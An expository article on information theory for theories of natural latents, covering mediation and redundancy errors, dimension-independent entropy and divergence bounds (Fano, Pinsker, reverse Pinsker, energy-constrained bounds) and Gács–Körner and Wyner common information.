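# Dimension-independent bounds and why they matter for theories of learned representations

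## Abstractions, errors in bits, and the constants in front of them

A dimension-independent bound is an inequality whose constant stays the same however large or detailed the objects in it become. Such bounds have become important to theories of abstraction, which aim to predict when two minds, human or artificial, that observe the same world will summarise it with the same hidden variables. A *latent variable*, or latent, is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A model's *observables* are the parts of the world it predicts.

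Two models can make the same predictions and have different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point famous, arguing that theories can agree on everything anyone could observe and still differ completely in their internal structure. In practice, though, concepts do seem to carry over from one mind to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. They prove that any latent meeting two conditions, mediation and redundancy, can be translated into the terms of a broad class of other models.

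Real data almost never meet such conditions exactly, so the theorems have approximate versions, in which the premises hold up to a small error and the conclusion holds up to a somewhat larger one. A constant determines how much larger. If that constant grows with the size of the system, the theorem may be true but useless for a photograph or a page of text.

### Measuring information

Both the conditions and their errors come from information theory, where the usual unit is the bit. *Entropy* is the uncertainty in a variable, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that it takes, on average, to find out its value:

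H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A variable with N possible values has at most log₂ N bits, and reaches that maximum when all N are equally likely.

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains in X, on average, after someone learns Y:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

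Suppose Ann watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Someone who hears her report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The report has removed the other 0.53 bits, and this reduction is the *mutual information* between report and coin:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin gives exactly as much information about Ann's report as her report gives about the coin. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent.

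*Conditional mutual information* is what X and Y still share once a third variable Z is given:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose Ben watches the same toss and makes mistakes at the same rate as Ann, but independently of hers. Their reports share 0.32 bits, since both are evidence about the same coin. Given the actual result of the toss, the reports share no information, because Ann's and Ben's mistakes are independent. Conditioning can also increase shared information. Two independent fair coins share no information, but given whether they matched, either coin determines the other, so they share 1 bit.

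The last quantity compares two probability distributions. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the expected number of extra bits that it costs to record data from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a code built for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, while the best code would average about 0.47 bits over a long run. The divergence is therefore 0.53 bits. If the coin is fair and the code is built for the lopsided one, the divergence is 0.74 bits. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. It is also infinite whenever an outcome has zero probability under Q but not under P.

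Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This is convenient for theories of abstraction, whose conditions require certain variables to be independent, because KL divergence measures in bits how far each condition is from holding.

### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one small chunk of the gas, and let Y be the same for another chunk some distance away. Almost all of this detail is specific to one chunk, but both chunks have the same temperature.

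Temperature *mediates* between the chunks, meaning that once the temperature is known, the exact state of X adds almost nothing to a prediction of Y. The mediation error of a latent is the information X still provides about Y once the latent is known, I(X;Y|latent). Temperature is also *redundant* across the chunks, because a careful measurement of either chunk is enough to find it.

A mediator must contain at least everything that X and Y share, whereas a redundant latent can contain only what they share. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, describes the conditions in much this way. The single bit "is the gas above 50 °C?" is redundant because either chunk of gas is enough to determine it. But it is a poor mediator, because when the gas is below 50 °C, we can still learn from one chunk whether the other is at 10 °C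 or 40 °C. The complete molecular state of X mediates perfectly, since nothing about X is left to learn once X is given, but it isn't redundant because nobody could reconstruct it from Y. Temperature meets both conditions, and a latent that does so is called a *natural latent*.

Redundancy has a weaker and a stronger definition, and much of the later mathematics is about getting from one to the other.

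- A **stochastic natural latent**, written V, has a small mediation error I(X;Y|V) and small stochastic redundancy errors I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X). Once one chunk is given, the other adds almost nothing about V.
- A **deterministic natural latent**, written Γ, has a small mediation error I(X;Y|Γ) and small deterministic redundancy errors H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y). Either chunk alone settles the value of Γ almost completely.

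Wentworth and Lorell treat the deterministic errors as KL divergences too, by measuring how well X mediates between Γ and a second copy of Γ. The two copies can be independent given X only if X determines Γ, and the error in that independence is exactly H(Γ|X). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes this quantity as the average number of additional bits that someone who knows X would need to specify the latent.

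A stochastic natural latent can include any amount of irrelevant noise, but a deterministic one can include very little. For example, if V is the temperature paired with an unrelated coin toss, neither chunk contains any information about the coin. The second chunk therefore adds nothing about it once the first is given, and the stochastic errors do not change. Both deterministic errors rise by one bit, because no measurement of the gas can reveal how the coin fell.

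Adding a coin toss to a thermometer reading adds noise, and a milder version of this problem is hard to avoid. When the temperature is written to twenty decimal places, a small chunk of gas determines only the first few digits, so the later digits behave much like noise. Rounding them away lowers H(Γ|X), but rounding too far raises the mediation error, because the chunks again share information that the rounded temperature leaves out.

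Because I(Γ;Y|X) cannot exceed H(Γ|X), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger, but the converse is harder to prove.

Some systems have no good natural latent of either kind. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier exposition of the theory, gives the example of two flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The bias mediates perfectly between the flips, but a single flip is very weak evidence about it. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, each stochastic redundancy error is about 0.20 bits, which exceeds the 0.08 bits of shared information that the latent is meant to explain. The bias is a much better natural latent for two batches of 1,000 flips, because either batch gives a fairly precise estimate of it.

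### The exact case

When all the errors are zero, natural latents have a simple structure. Suppose the gas is either cold or hot with equal probability, and each chunk has only four possible states. In the table below, the rows are the states of X, the columns are the states of Y, and each cell holds the probability of that combination.

| | y1 (cold) | y2 (cold) | y3 (hot) | y4 (hot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
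| **x1 (cold)** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **x2 (cold)** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **x3 (hot)** | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **x4 (hot)** | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All the probability lies in two blocks, and either the row or the column is enough to determine the block. Within a block, X and Y are independent. In the hot block, for example, y3 is four times as likely as y4 in every row. The label "cold" or "hot" is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent. Its entropy is 1 bit, equal to the mutual information between X and Y.

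If an exact stochastic natural latent V exists, the table must have this shape. Zero redundancy error means that for every combination (x, y) that can occur, V has the same distribution given x, given y, or given both. All the nonzero cells in a row share the same x, so they give the same distribution for V, and likewise for columns. Suppose we group the nonzero cells by their distribution for V and give each group a label. Either observable alone determines the label. Within a group, V is independent of which cell occurred, so conditioning on V doesn't change the joint distribution of X and Y there. But X and Y are independent given V, and they remain so within a group, because restricting to a group only selects certain rows and columns. X and Y are therefore independent given the label, which makes the label a deterministic natural latent.

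In the exact case, then, going from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one adds no error. But the exact case is very fragile. If every cell has positive probability, however small, the whole table becomes a single block with a single label. *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that a distribution with no zeros has an exact natural latent only if the observables are completely independent, and then the latent is trivial.

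Suppose a rare fluctuation makes the two chunks disagree about hot and cold one time in a thousand. Temperature then no longer counts as an abstraction under the exact theory. The approximate theory seems to describe the gas much more sensibly. If Γ is the label of chunk X, the mediation error is still zero, X still determines Γ exactly, and 0.011 bits of uncertainty about Γ remain after seeing Y.

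### What a bound has to deliver

An approximate theorem has the form "if the premises hold within ε, then the conclusion holds within Cε". Here, the question is whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent with total error ε guarantees a deterministic one with total error at most Cε. In the thermometer example, this means asking whether we can always choose a level of rounding that keeps the total error within that bound.

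A theorem like this is useful only if C is known and moderate, partly because a bad deterministic latent always exists. A constant latent, such as the number 7, has no redundancy error, because its value is known without observing X or Y, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). Any bound larger than I(X;Y) is empty, because a constant latent already satisfies it.

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each observable is a passage of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible passages, called the observable's *alphabet size*, is 100,000 to the power 1,000, or a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. Its logarithm, about 16,600 bits, is the space needed to write down one passage.

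Suppose a latent, perhaps the topic and style that two passages share, is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of ε = 0.01 bits. Many entropy inequalities contain the logarithm of the alphabet size, which is about 16,600 bits here. A bound of ε times that logarithm allows an error of 166 bits in the conclusion, enough to specify ten tokens. If the two passages share less than 166 bits of information, the bound is vacuous.

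A bound of 96ε, by comparison, allows an error of about 1 bit for passages of 1,000 tokens, and the same for passages of a million tokens if ε has not changed. The number comes from the line of work begun by Lorell (2026) in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, whose computer-checked theorem provides one constant for all finite alphabets. The logarithmic bound is tighter for passages of up to five tokens, but from six tokens on 96ε is tighter by a growing margin.

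Whether 1 bit is a small error depends on how much information the latent has to capture. If the passages share 100 bits of topic and style, a latent with 1 bit of error captures nearly all of that information. If they share only the answer to one yes-or-no question, a latent with the same error could miss it entirely.

### Three meanings of dimension

"Dimension" can refer to several quantities, and a constant may be free of one while it still depends on another.

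The token example involves *alphabet size*, which is the number of possible passages. Doubling the length of a passage squares this number, and even its logarithm grows in proportion to the length.

Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the *number of observables*, which depends on how the data are grouped. A thousand rolls of a biased die can count as two observables of 500 rolls each or as a thousand observables of one roll each, so the same data can give different bounds. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the two large groups, which also make redundancy easier to satisfy because 500 rolls, unlike one roll, give a decent estimate of the bias. Grouping makes each observable's alphabet enormous, though, so the recommendation works best with bounds that do not depend on alphabet size.

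*Vector dimension* applies to continuous variables. A neural network may represent a piece of text as a list of several thousand real numbers, and the vector dimension is the length of that list. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits to write down, so even a single coordinate can make a deterministic redundancy error infinite. Rounding connects vector dimension to alphabet size. If each of d coordinates can take 256 values, the alphabet has 256 to the power d members, and its logarithm is 8d bits. A bound that scales with this logarithm grows in proportion to d, while a constant that holds for every finite alphabet stays the same for any number of coordinates and any finite number of values per coordinate. However, rounding may change ε.

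More generally, ε may well grow with the size of the system even when the constant C does not depend on dimension. Suppose a thousand independent containers of the gas sit side by side, and the chunks in each disagree one time in a thousand. Errors and shared information both add across containers, so the total error rises from 0.011 bits to about 11 bits, and the chunks on one side share about 989 bits with the chunks on the other. Cε is then a thousand times larger, although C is unchanged.

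With C = 2, the bound would be 23 bits out of 989, which is a strong result. With C = 96, it is about 1,095 bits, which is worse than the error from using a constant, such as the number 7, as the abstraction. The larger constant gives an informative bound only for a cleaner system. If the chunks disagree once in ten thousand times, 96ε is about 141 bits, while the chunks share nearly 1,000 bits.

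## Which entropy inequalities survive large alphabets

The constant in an approximate theorem comes from the inequalities in its proof. Some standard inequalities in information theory have constants that don't depend on the size of the alphabet. Others contain the logarithm of the alphabet size, or one over the probability of the rarest outcome, and using one of these even once can put that factor in the theorem's final bound.

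### Inequalities with fixed constants

The *chain rule* splits what two variables tell us into what one tells us and what the other then adds:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

*Non-negativity* means that entropy, mutual information (conditional or not) and KL divergence are never below zero. For entropy this holds only for discrete variables, because differential entropy, the continuous version, can be negative.

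*Data processing* is the rule that no calculation on Y can create new information about X. It follows from the other two rules. Suppose someone computes Z from Y, perhaps adding random noise. Z then adds nothing about X once Y is given, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Expanding I(X;Y,Z) in both orders gives

I(X;Y) + 0 = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

and because the last term cannot be negative, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A proof that uses only these three rules adds and subtracts information quantities and drops terms that cannot be negative. Its constant counts how often each premise enters. For example, suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl each keep notes on the same events, and call the notes A, B and C. Then

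H(A|C) ≤ H(A,B|C) = H(B|C) + H(A|B,C) ≤ H(B|C) + H(A|B)

If Carl's notes leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about Ben's, and Ben's leave 0.1 bits about Ann's, then Carl's leave at most 0.3 bits about Ann's. This is true whether each set of notes is one digit or a thousand pages, because no step in the proof depends on how many values a variable can take. The bound does depend on the length of the chain, and for a thousand note-takers it is the sum of 999 such uncertainties.

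*Pinsker's inequality* also has a fixed constant, and it turns bits into probabilities. The *total variation distance* δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence:

δ ≤ √(D(P‖Q) × ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 √D(P‖Q)

*Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026) states Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule for KL divergence on any standard Borel space, a class that includes finite alphabets, the real numbers and infinite sequences. A mediation error of 0.01 bits therefore puts the joint distribution of X, Y and the latent within a total variation distance of 0.059 of one in which X and Y are exactly independent given the latent, for passages of any length. The bound's weakness is that it scales with the square root of the error, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 cuts the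 guaranteed distance only by a factor of 10. The square root cannot be removed, because two nearly fair coins whose probabilities of heads differ by δ have a KL divergence of only about 2.9δ² bits.

Pinsker's inequality has no factor that depends on alphabet size because the general case reduces to a pair of coins. If we record only whether the event on which P and Q differ most happened, P and Q become two coins with the same total variation distance as before. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the coins is no larger than the divergence between P and Q. Any lower bound on KL divergence in terms of total variation distance that holds for all pairs of coins therefore holds for every alphabet.

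Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, use a more general version of this argument, a 2011 theorem of Harremoës and Vajda. It applies to all *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. These include total variation, KL divergence and the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL divergences of P and of Q from their equal mixture. According to the theorem, coins and averages over coins produce every pair of values that two f-divergences can take. Dorent and colleagues needed only coins to find the best possible lower bound on KL divergence in terms of Jensen–Shannon divergence, and they applied this bound to training neural networks.

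### How the alphabet size gets in

A variable with N possible values has at most log₂ N bits of entropy. This bound causes problems only when a proof applies it to an unlikely part of a distribution and nothing else is known about that part.

*Fano's inequality* does exactly that. Suppose someone guesses Y from X and is wrong with probability ε. Write h(ε) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Then

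H(Y|X) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(N − 1)

To tell the guesser the true value of Y, we can first say whether the guess was right, which takes h(ε) bits on average. If it was wrong, we must say which of the other N − 1 values is correct, which takes up to log₂(N − 1) bits.

The logarithmic term in Fano's inequality can't be improved without further assumptions. Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, writes the inequality as an exact maximum, meaning that for every error probability up to 1 − 1/N, where N is the alphabet size, some pair of variables reaches the bound. This happens when all the remaining values are equally likely after a wrong guess.

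The *Fannes–Audenaert inequality* has the same form. It limits how far apart the entropies of two distributions can be when their total variation distance is δ, for δ up to 1 − 1/N:

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ δ log₂(N − 1) + h(δ)

Mark Fannes proved a looser version in 1973 for quantum states, whose entropy generalises Shannon entropy. In *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, Audenaert noticed that randomly generated pairs of states never reached Fannes's bound, and found a tighter bound that follows the edge of the region those pairs fill.

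*Effective logarithmic two-point Chowla bounds in every window* (2026), a number theory paper, uses an argument that derives the inequality for ordinary probabilities from Fano's. If V is drawn from P and W from Q, with the draws correlated so that they agree as often as possible, they differ with probability exactly δ. Then H(P) − H(Q) = H(V) − H(W) ≤ H(V|W). Since W is a guess at V that is wrong with probability δ, Fano's inequality bounds H(V|W) and gives the result.

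Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), so its bound contains the same factor. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) applies the inequality to each of the three entropies and adds the bounds. For two passages of 1,000 tokens and a distance of δ = 0.001, the total is about 66 bits. Conditional mutual information, which appears in the mediation and stochastic redundancy errors, combines four entropies, and *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) bounds it in the same way for finite alphabets.

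A better bound depends on the size of only one of the two alphabets. Alhejji and Smith proved in 2020 that H(X|Y) changes by at most δ log₂(N − 1) + h(δ), where N counts only the values of X. Writing I(X;Y) as H(X) − H(X|Y) and applying this inequality halves the bound for the two passages to 33 bits. *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy* (Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the inequality and settles the quantum case.

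The remaining dependence on alphabet size cannot be removed. Suppose two passages are usually blank, but one time in a thousand they are identical copies of one random passage. This distribution is within 0.001 of "always blank" in total variation distance, yet the two passages have 16.6 bits of mutual information.

### When entropy jumps

A simpler counterexample, and the standard one, starts with a variable that always equals 0, so its entropy is zero. It then moves a probability of 0.01 onto 2¹⁰⁰ other values, all equally likely. Encoding whether the value is still 0 now takes 0.08 bits, and in the one case in a hundred when it is not, encoding the value takes another 100 bits. The new entropy is 0.08 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.08 bits, although the two distributions differ by only 0.01. It would take 100 draws, on average, to see a value other than 0.

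With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ other values, the same 0.01 adds 100 bits. So no function of δ alone can bound the change in entropy on every finite alphabet. A theorem with a universal constant therefore cannot assume that similar distributions have similar entropies.

Siu-Wai Ho and Raymond Yeung proved that all of Shannon's measures (entropy, conditional entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information) are discontinuous everywhere when the variables take values in a countably infinite set, such as the positive integers. *Refinement of Two Fundamental Tools in Information Theory* (Yeung, 2019) illustrates this with a sequence of distributions that spread a probability of 1/√(log₂ n) evenly over n values. As n grows, that probability shrinks to zero, but its contribution to the entropy, √(log₂ n) bits, grows without limit.

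The general theorems are stronger than the example. For any variable with finite entropy and any positive number c, some sequence of distributions converges to the variable's distribution, even in KL divergence, while the entropies converge to the variable's entropy plus c. For conditional mutual information, the limit can be infinite. So a model could get ever closer to the true distribution in KL divergence while its mediation error for the same latent grew without bound.

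Yeung also gives a less formal example, in which a child hides in a shopping mall with one large blue room and some smaller green ones. With two green rooms, the child is in the blue room half the time, and the entropy of the child's location is 1.5 bits. With 4,096 much smaller green rooms, the chance that the child is in the blue room rises to 74%, but the entropy also rises, to about 3.9 bits. The second mall is therefore better for a searcher who can check only one room, but worse for one who must find the child every time.

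### Replacing alphabet size with a constraint

The counterexamples need somewhere to put the moved probability, and a limit on the average size of a variable can take that room away. For quantum systems the natural limit is on average energy. Winter gave the first explicit bounds of this kind in *Tight uniform continuity bounds for quantum entropies* (2015), because the Fannes form is trivial in infinite dimensions. Becker, Datta and Jabbour then found a tight bound for ordinary random variables in *From Classical to Quantum* (2021). If X and Y take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, both have a mean of at most E, and their distributions differ by δ ≤ E/(E + 1), then

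|H(X) − H(Y)| ≤ E h(δ/E) + h(δ)

If the number of misprints on a page has a mean of at most 10 and δ = 0.01, the entropies differ by at most 0.2 bits. The bound cannot depend on the alphabet size, because the alphabet is infinite.

The formula is consistent with the example with 2¹⁰⁰ values. If those values are the integers from 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, the mean is about 6 × 10²⁷, and the bound is 1.09 bits, while the true difference is 1.08 bits. The logarithm of E/δ roughly replaces the logarithm of the alphabet size, which helps only when E is moderate.

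*Optimal continuity bound for the von Neumann entropy under energy constraints* (Becker, Datta and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to every δ and replaced the mean with a general cost, which assigns a number to each value. The number of values must grow more slowly than exponentially with their cost.

Text does not fit this condition well. The obvious quantity to cap is a passage's length, but the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length. Suppose a model produces a random passage of a billion tokens with probability one in a million. This adds 1,000 tokens to the average length and about 16,600 bits to the entropy. A random passage of a trillion tokens with probability one in a billion adds the same amounts, though the change in the distribution is a thousand times smaller. Capping the average length therefore does not make entropy continuous.

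A different constraint avoids costs altogether. The *surprise* of an outcome is log(1/p), so entropy is average surprise. Cohen, Kontorovich and colleagues, in *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation*, limit the average of surprise raised to some power α above 1. With α = 2, and surprise measured in natural logarithms, their bound is

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ √(2δ) × √(8 + S(P) + S(Q))

where S is the average squared surprise and no outcome's probability may differ by one half or more. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ values, it gives 1.6 bits.

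Cohen and colleagues also show that α = 1 is not enough, so an upper limit on both entropies does not guarantee that they are close. The bound is dimension-free in that alphabet size does not appear in it. But its right-hand side still grows with length for long and varied passages, because average squared surprise is at least the square of the entropy.

*Semicontinuity bounds for the von Neumann entropy and partial majorization* (Shirokov, 2025) gives the most recent bounds with an energy constraint. It tightens such bounds for cases where one distribution is also, in a partial sense, more concentrated than the other, and it includes versions for ordinary entropy. Newer bounds on conditional entropy still include a dimension. Berta and colleagues list an energy-constrained version of their July 2026 theorem as future work, and the bounds in *Fully quantum fidelity-based entropic continuity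 bounds* (October 2026) depend on the dimension of the system whose entropy they control.

### Guessing a latent and writing it down

Deterministic natural latents have small conditional entropies H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y). In practice, people often care about the slightly different question of whether someone who sees X can name the value of Γ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "determined by" through conditional entropy and leaves open, in a footnote, whether this implies that some function of X equals the latent with high probability.

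It does, with no alphabet factor. For any variables X and Y, the best guess at Y from X is wrong with probability at most 1 − 2^(−H(Y|X)). The derivation takes two lines:

1. Given X = x, average surprise is at least the surprise of the likeliest value of Y, so that value has probability at least 2^(−H(Y|X=x)).
2. The function 2^(−t) is convex, so the average of this quantity over x is at least 2^(−H(Y|X)), which is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the best guess is right.

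The bound is exact when Y is equally likely to be any of k values and X gives no information about Y, because the entropy is then log₂ k and the best guess fails with probability 1 − 1/k.

*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists this inequality along with another, that the error is at most half of H(Y|X) in bits. Several authors proved the second one for finite alphabets, and its factor of one half doesn't depend on the alphabet's size. The second bound is tighter below 1 bit, and the exponential one is tighter above. If H(Γ|X) is 0.01 bits, someone who sees X can name Γ correctly at least 99.5% of the time, and at 1 bit they can do so at least half the time. These guarantees hold even if the latent Γ could take any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values.

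The converse implication is weaker because its bound depends on how many values Γ can take. If someone can name Γ from X 99.9% of the time, Fano's inequality limits H(Γ|X) to 0.017 bits when Γ is one of 50 topics, but only to 16.6 bits when Γ is a passage of 1,000 tokens. A latent that is uniformly random whenever the guess fails essentially reaches the latter limit. Sakai notes that on an infinite alphabet, the error probability can shrink to zero while the conditional entropy stays infinite. Sakai also observes that "reverse" Fano inequalities, which give the least conditional entropy compatible with a given error, do not require a finite alphabet.

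The 16.6 bits from Fano's inequality are small when measured per token. They are a thousandth of the 16,600 bits needed to write the passage down, and classical coding theorems usually don't need a tighter bound. But the errors of natural latents are measured in total bits, and an error of 16.6 bits would make a latent that captures only ten bits useless.

In *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, Ho and Verdú fix the distribution of the variable to be guessed and derive the tightest possible bound on conditional entropy from that distribution and the error probability. Their bound also applies to infinite alphabets. For a count that follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, it is finite, while Fano's inequality gives no bound. But it requires knowing the distribution of the latent, which a theorem about all possible latents cannot assume.

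### Rare events on small alphabets

Constants can also be unbounded when the alphabet is small. Suppose that one coin lands heads with probability 0.01 and another with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The total variation distance between them is 0.01, but the KL divergence of the first from the second is 0.92 bits, and it grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

Pinsker's inequality therefore has no converse with a fixed constant, even for coins. The converses that do exist, called *reverse Pinsker inequalities*, need further information. For a finite alphabet on which Q gives every value a probability of at least q > 0, a simple version is

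D(P‖Q) ≤ log₂(1 + 2δ²/q)

*Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence as a Function* (2015) proves a slightly stronger bound, which improves on an earlier one by Csiszár and Talata by at least a factor of two. The bound needs the 1/q because when two coins have small probabilities of heads, q and q + δ, with δ much smaller than q, their divergence is about 0.72δ²/q bits. On an alphabet of N symbols, the probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest probability q is at most 1/N and 1/q is at least N.

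What causes the trouble is the ratio of the two probabilities. Let M > 1 be a number such that P never gives an outcome more than M times the probability that Q gives it. Then

D(P‖Q) ≤ δ × M log₂ M / (M − 1)

on any alphabet. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) tightens an inequality of this kind for general probability measures, and *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) finds the best possible bounds when both the largest and the smallest ratios are available. With M = 2, the divergence is at most 2δ bits.

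This explains why the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a bound that doesn't depend on alphabet size. It compares P and Q with their half-and-half mixture, and neither gives any outcome more than twice the probability the mixture does. The distance from each to the mixture is δ/2, so each of the two KL divergences is at most δ bits, and so is their average. For the coins above, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.005 bits.

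The table compares the two kinds of blow-up. In both columns, the two distributions differ by at most 0.01.

| k | Entropy added by spreading probability 0.01 over 2ᵏ new values (bits) | KL divergence of a coin with heads probability 0.01 from one with 2⁻ᵏ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 10.08 | 9.92 |
| 10,000 | 100.08 | 99.92 |

The numbers in the two columns are nearly the same, but a different quantity grows without bound in each. In the entropy column, the KL divergence of the original distribution from the new one stays at 0.014 bits however large k becomes. In the coin column, there are only two outcomes, and the entropies never differ by more than 0.08 bits.

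The two problems need different remedies. Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence fixes the problem with the coins but not the one in the entropy column, where the entropy jumped even though the divergence was already small. There, a proof has to limit how much the unlikely values can contribute, or avoid comparing entropies across two distributions. A proof with no alphabet factors can still fail on a rare event, as happened in 2025 to an argument about natural latents that replaced a latent with a fresh draw based on only one observable.

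## Shared information: from exact theorems to approximate ones, 1972 to 2022

In the early 1970s, information theorists began to ask what two correlated variables have in common. Mutual information measures how many bits they share, but there may be no variable that consists of exactly those bits. For example, if Ann and Ben report the same coin toss and each is wrong one time in ten, their reports share 0.32 bits, but it is hard to identify a variable that contains just those bits.

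### Two definitions of common information

Peter Gács and János Körner gave one answer in 1973. Their *common information* is the entropy of the most detailed variable that one person could compute from X alone and another could compute from Y alone:

GK(X;Y) = max H(G), subject to H(G|X) = H(G|Y) = 0

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) describes how to find G. The method draws a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and joins two dots if their values can occur together. The drawing has one or more connected pieces, and G is the label of the piece that contains the observed values. For the table of cold and hot gas, the drawing has two pieces, so G is the label "cold" or "hot".

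Aaron Wyner's definition, from 1975, starts with mediation instead. It is the least information about the pair that a variable W can contain if it makes X and Y independent:

Wyner(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), subject to I(X;Y|W) = 0

Ann's and Ben's reports are independent given the actual result of the toss. That result contains 0.74 bits of information about the two reports together, more than twice what either report contains about the other. Wyner showed that no other variable that makes the reports independent contains less information about them.

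*A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) notes that mutual information always lies between the two quantities. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) adds that each equals the mutual information only when X and Y are independent given G. In that case, G is an exact natural latent.

When they differ, the gaps measure the errors of latents. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied a cryptographic problem in which two people generate correlated data without learning too much about each other's. They introduced the *region of tension*, which Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, writes as the set of all triples

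⟨I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X), I(X;Y|Z)⟩

where Z can be any variable. These are the two stochastic redundancy errors and the mediation error of Z, so a good stochastic natural latent is a point near the origin. Among latents with no redundancy error, the smallest mediation error is I(X;Y) − GK(X;Y). Among latents with no mediation error, the smallest total redundancy error is Wyner(X;Y) − I(X;Y), which is 0.42 bits for Ann and Ben.

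Csirmaz also uses the fact that, given any joint latent for two independent systems, we can find a latent for each system such that their total error is no greater than the joint latent's. The smallest total error for a thousand identical containers of gas is therefore exactly a thousand times the smallest error for one.

### Why exact agreement is brittle

Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it. Then G is the bit itself, and GK(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong with some small probability p, all four combinations of values can occur, so the drawing becomes a single piece and GK(X;Y) drops to zero. With p = 0.001, the mutual information is still 0.989 bits and Wyner's quantity is 0.999 bits. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) notes that X and Y can be highly correlated "and yet have nothing explicitly in common".

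Gács and Körner proved in "Common information is far less than mutual information" that the two observers cannot get around this by collecting more data. Suppose each observer sees one side of n independent noisy pairs and computes a summary. If each observer's per-pair uncertainty about the other's summary shrinks to zero as n grows, the per-pair entropy of the summaries must shrink to zero too.

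Hans Witsenhausen strengthened the result in 1975. According to *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015), Witsenhausen showed that without an exact common part, two observers cannot extract even a single common random bit. The proof uses the *maximal correlation* of Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi:

ρₘ(X;Y) = sup E[f(X)g(Y)]

Here f and g assign numbers to the values of X and Y so that f(X) and g(Y) each have mean 0 and variance 1. Maximal correlation is therefore the highest correlation possible when the two variables are scored separately. It is 0 only if X and Y are independent. On finite alphabets, it is 1 exactly when a non-constant G exists.

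*Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models* (2026) explains that the maximal correlation between two binary variables is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation, because every function of a binary variable is linear. A copy that is wrong with probability p < 1/2 therefore has a maximal correlation of 1 − 2p with the original.

Witsenhausen proved that if the pairs (X₁,Y₁) and (X₂,Y₂) are independent of each other, the maximal correlation between (X₁,X₂) and (Y₁,Y₂) is the larger of the two pairs' separate values. A million independent copies of a noisy pair therefore have the same maximal correlation as one copy.

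This limits how often the observers can agree. Two fair bits that disagree with probability d have a correlation of 1 − 2d. If the observers compute such bits from their noisy data, the correlation is at most 1 − 2p, so d is at least p. With p = 0.001, fair bits computed from a million pairs still disagree at least one time in a thousand, and reading off the first pair achieves that rate. A majority vote over many pairs gives about 2% disagreement, because small differences matter when the vote is close.

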